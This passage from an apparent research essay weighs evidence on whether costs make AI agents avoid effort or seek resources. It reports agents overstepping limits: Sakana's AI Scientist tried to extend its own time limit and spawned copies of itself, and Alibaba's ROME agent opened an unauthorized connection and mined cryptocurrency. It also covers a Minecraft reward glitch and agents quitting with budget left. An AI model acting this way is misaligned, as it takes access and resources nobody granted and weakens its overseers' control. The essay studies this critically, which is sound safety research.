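With a $5 fee, every run ended before day 100. This is probably weak evidence about the agent's choices, because $500 covers a $5 fee for only 100 days even if the agent buys nothing. Without a fee, the agent had more money to spend on stock but sold no more than it did with a $2 fee. Backlund and Petersson suggest that without the pressure of a regular cost, the agent got stuck in loops, waiting for the next day instead of trying to sell.

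If they are right, the effect didn't come from careful calculation. One more profitable sale adds the same amount to net worth whether the daily fee is $0 or $2, so the fee gives a solvent agent no extra reason to sell. It might still work as a reminder, because the agent sees its balance fall every morning. But results varied so widely between runs that five runs per level are too few to tell.

This result doesn't separate the two claims either. A time cost seemed to go with more effort to make money, which looks like support for the incentive claim, but selling drinks was the agent's task. The experiment offered it nothing to buy that would make later work easier.

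*Vending-Bench* also shows that a stockpile can mislead an observer. In the run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet built up more and more products in storage, apparently because it ordered new products when the machine ran low and forgot the ones it already had. In its shortest run, the same model wrongly concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed, and then noticed that it was still paying the $2 fee. It tried to report the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, a response that neither claim predicts, even though the model had clearly represented the cost.

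A newer simulation, *AutoVend* (2026), has costs that create opposing incentives. The agent runs 20 machines that hold up to 200 items each. A visit to a machine costs 35 Chinese yuan however much work the staff do there, and each item in the warehouse costs 0.03 yuan a day in rent.

Suppose a machine sells 20 items a day. Refilling it daily costs 35 yuan a day, while filling it completely every ten days costs 3.5 yuan a day. The visit charge therefore encourages the agent to put more stock in each machine. Hoarding in the warehouse is discouraged by the rent, which is 900 yuan for 1,000 items over 30 days, and by the items expiring after 30 or 90 days. Raising the visit charge while holding the rent fixed would be a fair test of whether an agent acquires more stock to save trips.

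### Agents that took extra time or computing power

The best-known case of an agent trying to get more time involves a system from Sakana AI that generated ideas for machine-learning research, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments ran past a time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

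The time cost here was a hard deadline, which was part of the cause because without a limit there would have been nothing to extend. Making the experiments faster might have taken more work than changing the limit, in which case the system behaved as if it were averse to effort. But the system was not penalised for effort, nobody compared its behaviour under different limits, and it may have treated the limit as just another error to fix.

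The same system also used far more computing resources than its developers expected. In one run, its program kept starting new copies of itself until someone intervened, and in another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage by saving its progress too often. A careless programmer could do either by mistake, so neither is good evidence of resource-seeking.

The ROME case is more worrying. While Alibaba's team was training the agent with reinforcement learning, the company's security systems flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team matched the alerts to particular episodes and found that the agent had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and used some of the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was in the agent's task instructions or necessary for the tasks. The alerts recurred intermittently over several runs, which makes a one-off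 accident less likely.

ROME's training method penalizes delay. The agent earns a reward only if its program passes every test, and the method discounts that reward for each round of tool use between an action and the end of the task. This gives the agent a reason to finish in fewer rounds, but mining doesn't help it do that, and mining took computing power away from the agent's training.

*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" and doesn't connect them to the discount. "Side effects" seems more accurate than "instrumental", because the account of the incident doesn't mention the agent using any money it made. The case shows that an agent can take computing power that nobody offered it, but it doesn't strengthen or weaken either claim.

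Three older cases come from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results gathered partly from the researchers involved. In one, Google DeepMind trained a neural network to hold a very hot gas steady inside a fusion reactor by adjusting magnetic coils. The network managed it for two seconds, but it used coils intended for another purpose and put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Human engineers knew to avoid those coils, but the network's reward didn't include the strain. The team then removed the coils from the network's control and retrained it successfully. This fits the idea that agents overuse resources when they aren't penalized for using them, but the team cut off access instead of adding a penalty, so it didn't find out whether a penalty would have been enough.

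In the video game Minecraft, OpenAI rewarded an agent for obtaining items, including tools. A glitch let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without spending the materials, and the reward counted the fake item as real. Some agents learned to use the glitch and never got further, because a fake crafting table can't make a pickaxe. Agents that had learned to use real tools often enough had a reason to avoid the glitch, since a fake tool earned them a small reward at once but made them miss much larger rewards later.

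This case is the closest of these to the break-even argument, since making the real tool was worth the materials only to an agent with further uses for it. But the agent spent materials, not effort, and the designers rewarded tools directly. The case also suggests that an agent has to experience a tool's benefits before training can teach it to give up materials for one.

In one test of whether GPT-4 could operate independently, evaluators gave it a budget, and it paid a human worker to do a step it couldn't do itself. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers had suggested hiring somebody. There is no sign that the model hired the worker to save effort.

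### Budgets that agents don't use

However, there is a good deal of evidence that agents do too little with what they have. In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, all the models used their tools less as time went on. Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped selling after 44% of the average run, and o3-mini spent long periods just waiting for the next day. Most of the breakdowns began with a mistake about whether an order had arrived, so they look more like confusion than a wish to avoid work.

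More recent models also stop early. In 2026 experiments, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out a hidden judge's taste in poems by asking for scores. As its allowance of scores grew, it used more scores but a smaller share of the allowance. When it tried to finish and the software prompted it to keep working, it often replied that it had run out of useful ideas. On average it still had more than half of its 10,000 scores left.

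The text that had built up during the task seems to explain this better than an aversion to effort does. When the agent tried to finish, the experimenters replaced it with a fresh copy that had its predecessor's notes and files. The copies used much more of the allowance and got better results. If the model had a stable aversion to effort, each copy should have stopped at the same point, because it was the same model doing the same task with the same things left to try.

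Forcing the agent to use more of its budget didn't help much. When told it had to use 95% of its scores before finishing, it used them up by retesting old ideas in very large batches. Telling it that near-perfect results were possible improved its performance more, without increasing the number of scores it used. An agent can therefore leave its budget unused because it believes more work would be pointless. Early stopping is a poor safeguard because such an agent will leave resources alone only until that belief changes.

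Some agents use a lot of computing power when it is readily available. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran six long attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to speed up the training of a small language model. Each agent had constant access to four servers with powerful graphics processors. METR says the agents therefore ran many experiments, "likely inefficiently", and that experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR checked them.

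Easy access to a computer seems to have encouraged these agents to use it heavily, even when doing so achieved nothing. But using a computer they were given is different from seeking another one. METR also didn't compare them with agents that had to justify each experiment, so the attempts don't show how much that requirement would have restrained them.

### A test that would separate the two claims

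None of these studies offered agents a tool that would reduce their later effort and then varied how much effort actions took. Small changes to the Sugarscape-style world would allow this test. Suppose agents try to end with as much energy as possible, and can exchange 50 units of energy for boots that halve the energy they use to move. The experimenters run the world twice, with each move using 2 units in the first run and 4 in the second. Staying put uses 1 unit in both.

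| Choice | When a move uses 2 units | When a move uses 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a food source 30 steps away | Yes, 30 units more than staying put, for a gain of 50 | No, 90 units more than staying put, for a gain of 50 |
| Buy the boots with 40 moves ahead | No, they would save 40 units | Yes, they would save 80 units |

If agents behaved this way, both claims would be true of the same agents in the same world. When moving took more effort, the agents would stop fetching distant food and would get the boots. Getting the boots takes a fixed amount of energy, so the effort of moving doesn't cancel out as effort did for the cart.

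Researchers could also use the same world to test whether a penalty on moving during training produces only efficient habits or an aversion to effort. They could train one group of agents with the penalty and another without it, then offer boots to both groups for the first time after training. If the penalty had produced only efficient habits, the first group would take short routes and ignore the boots. If it had produced an aversion to effort, the first group would buy boots for long trips but not for short ones.
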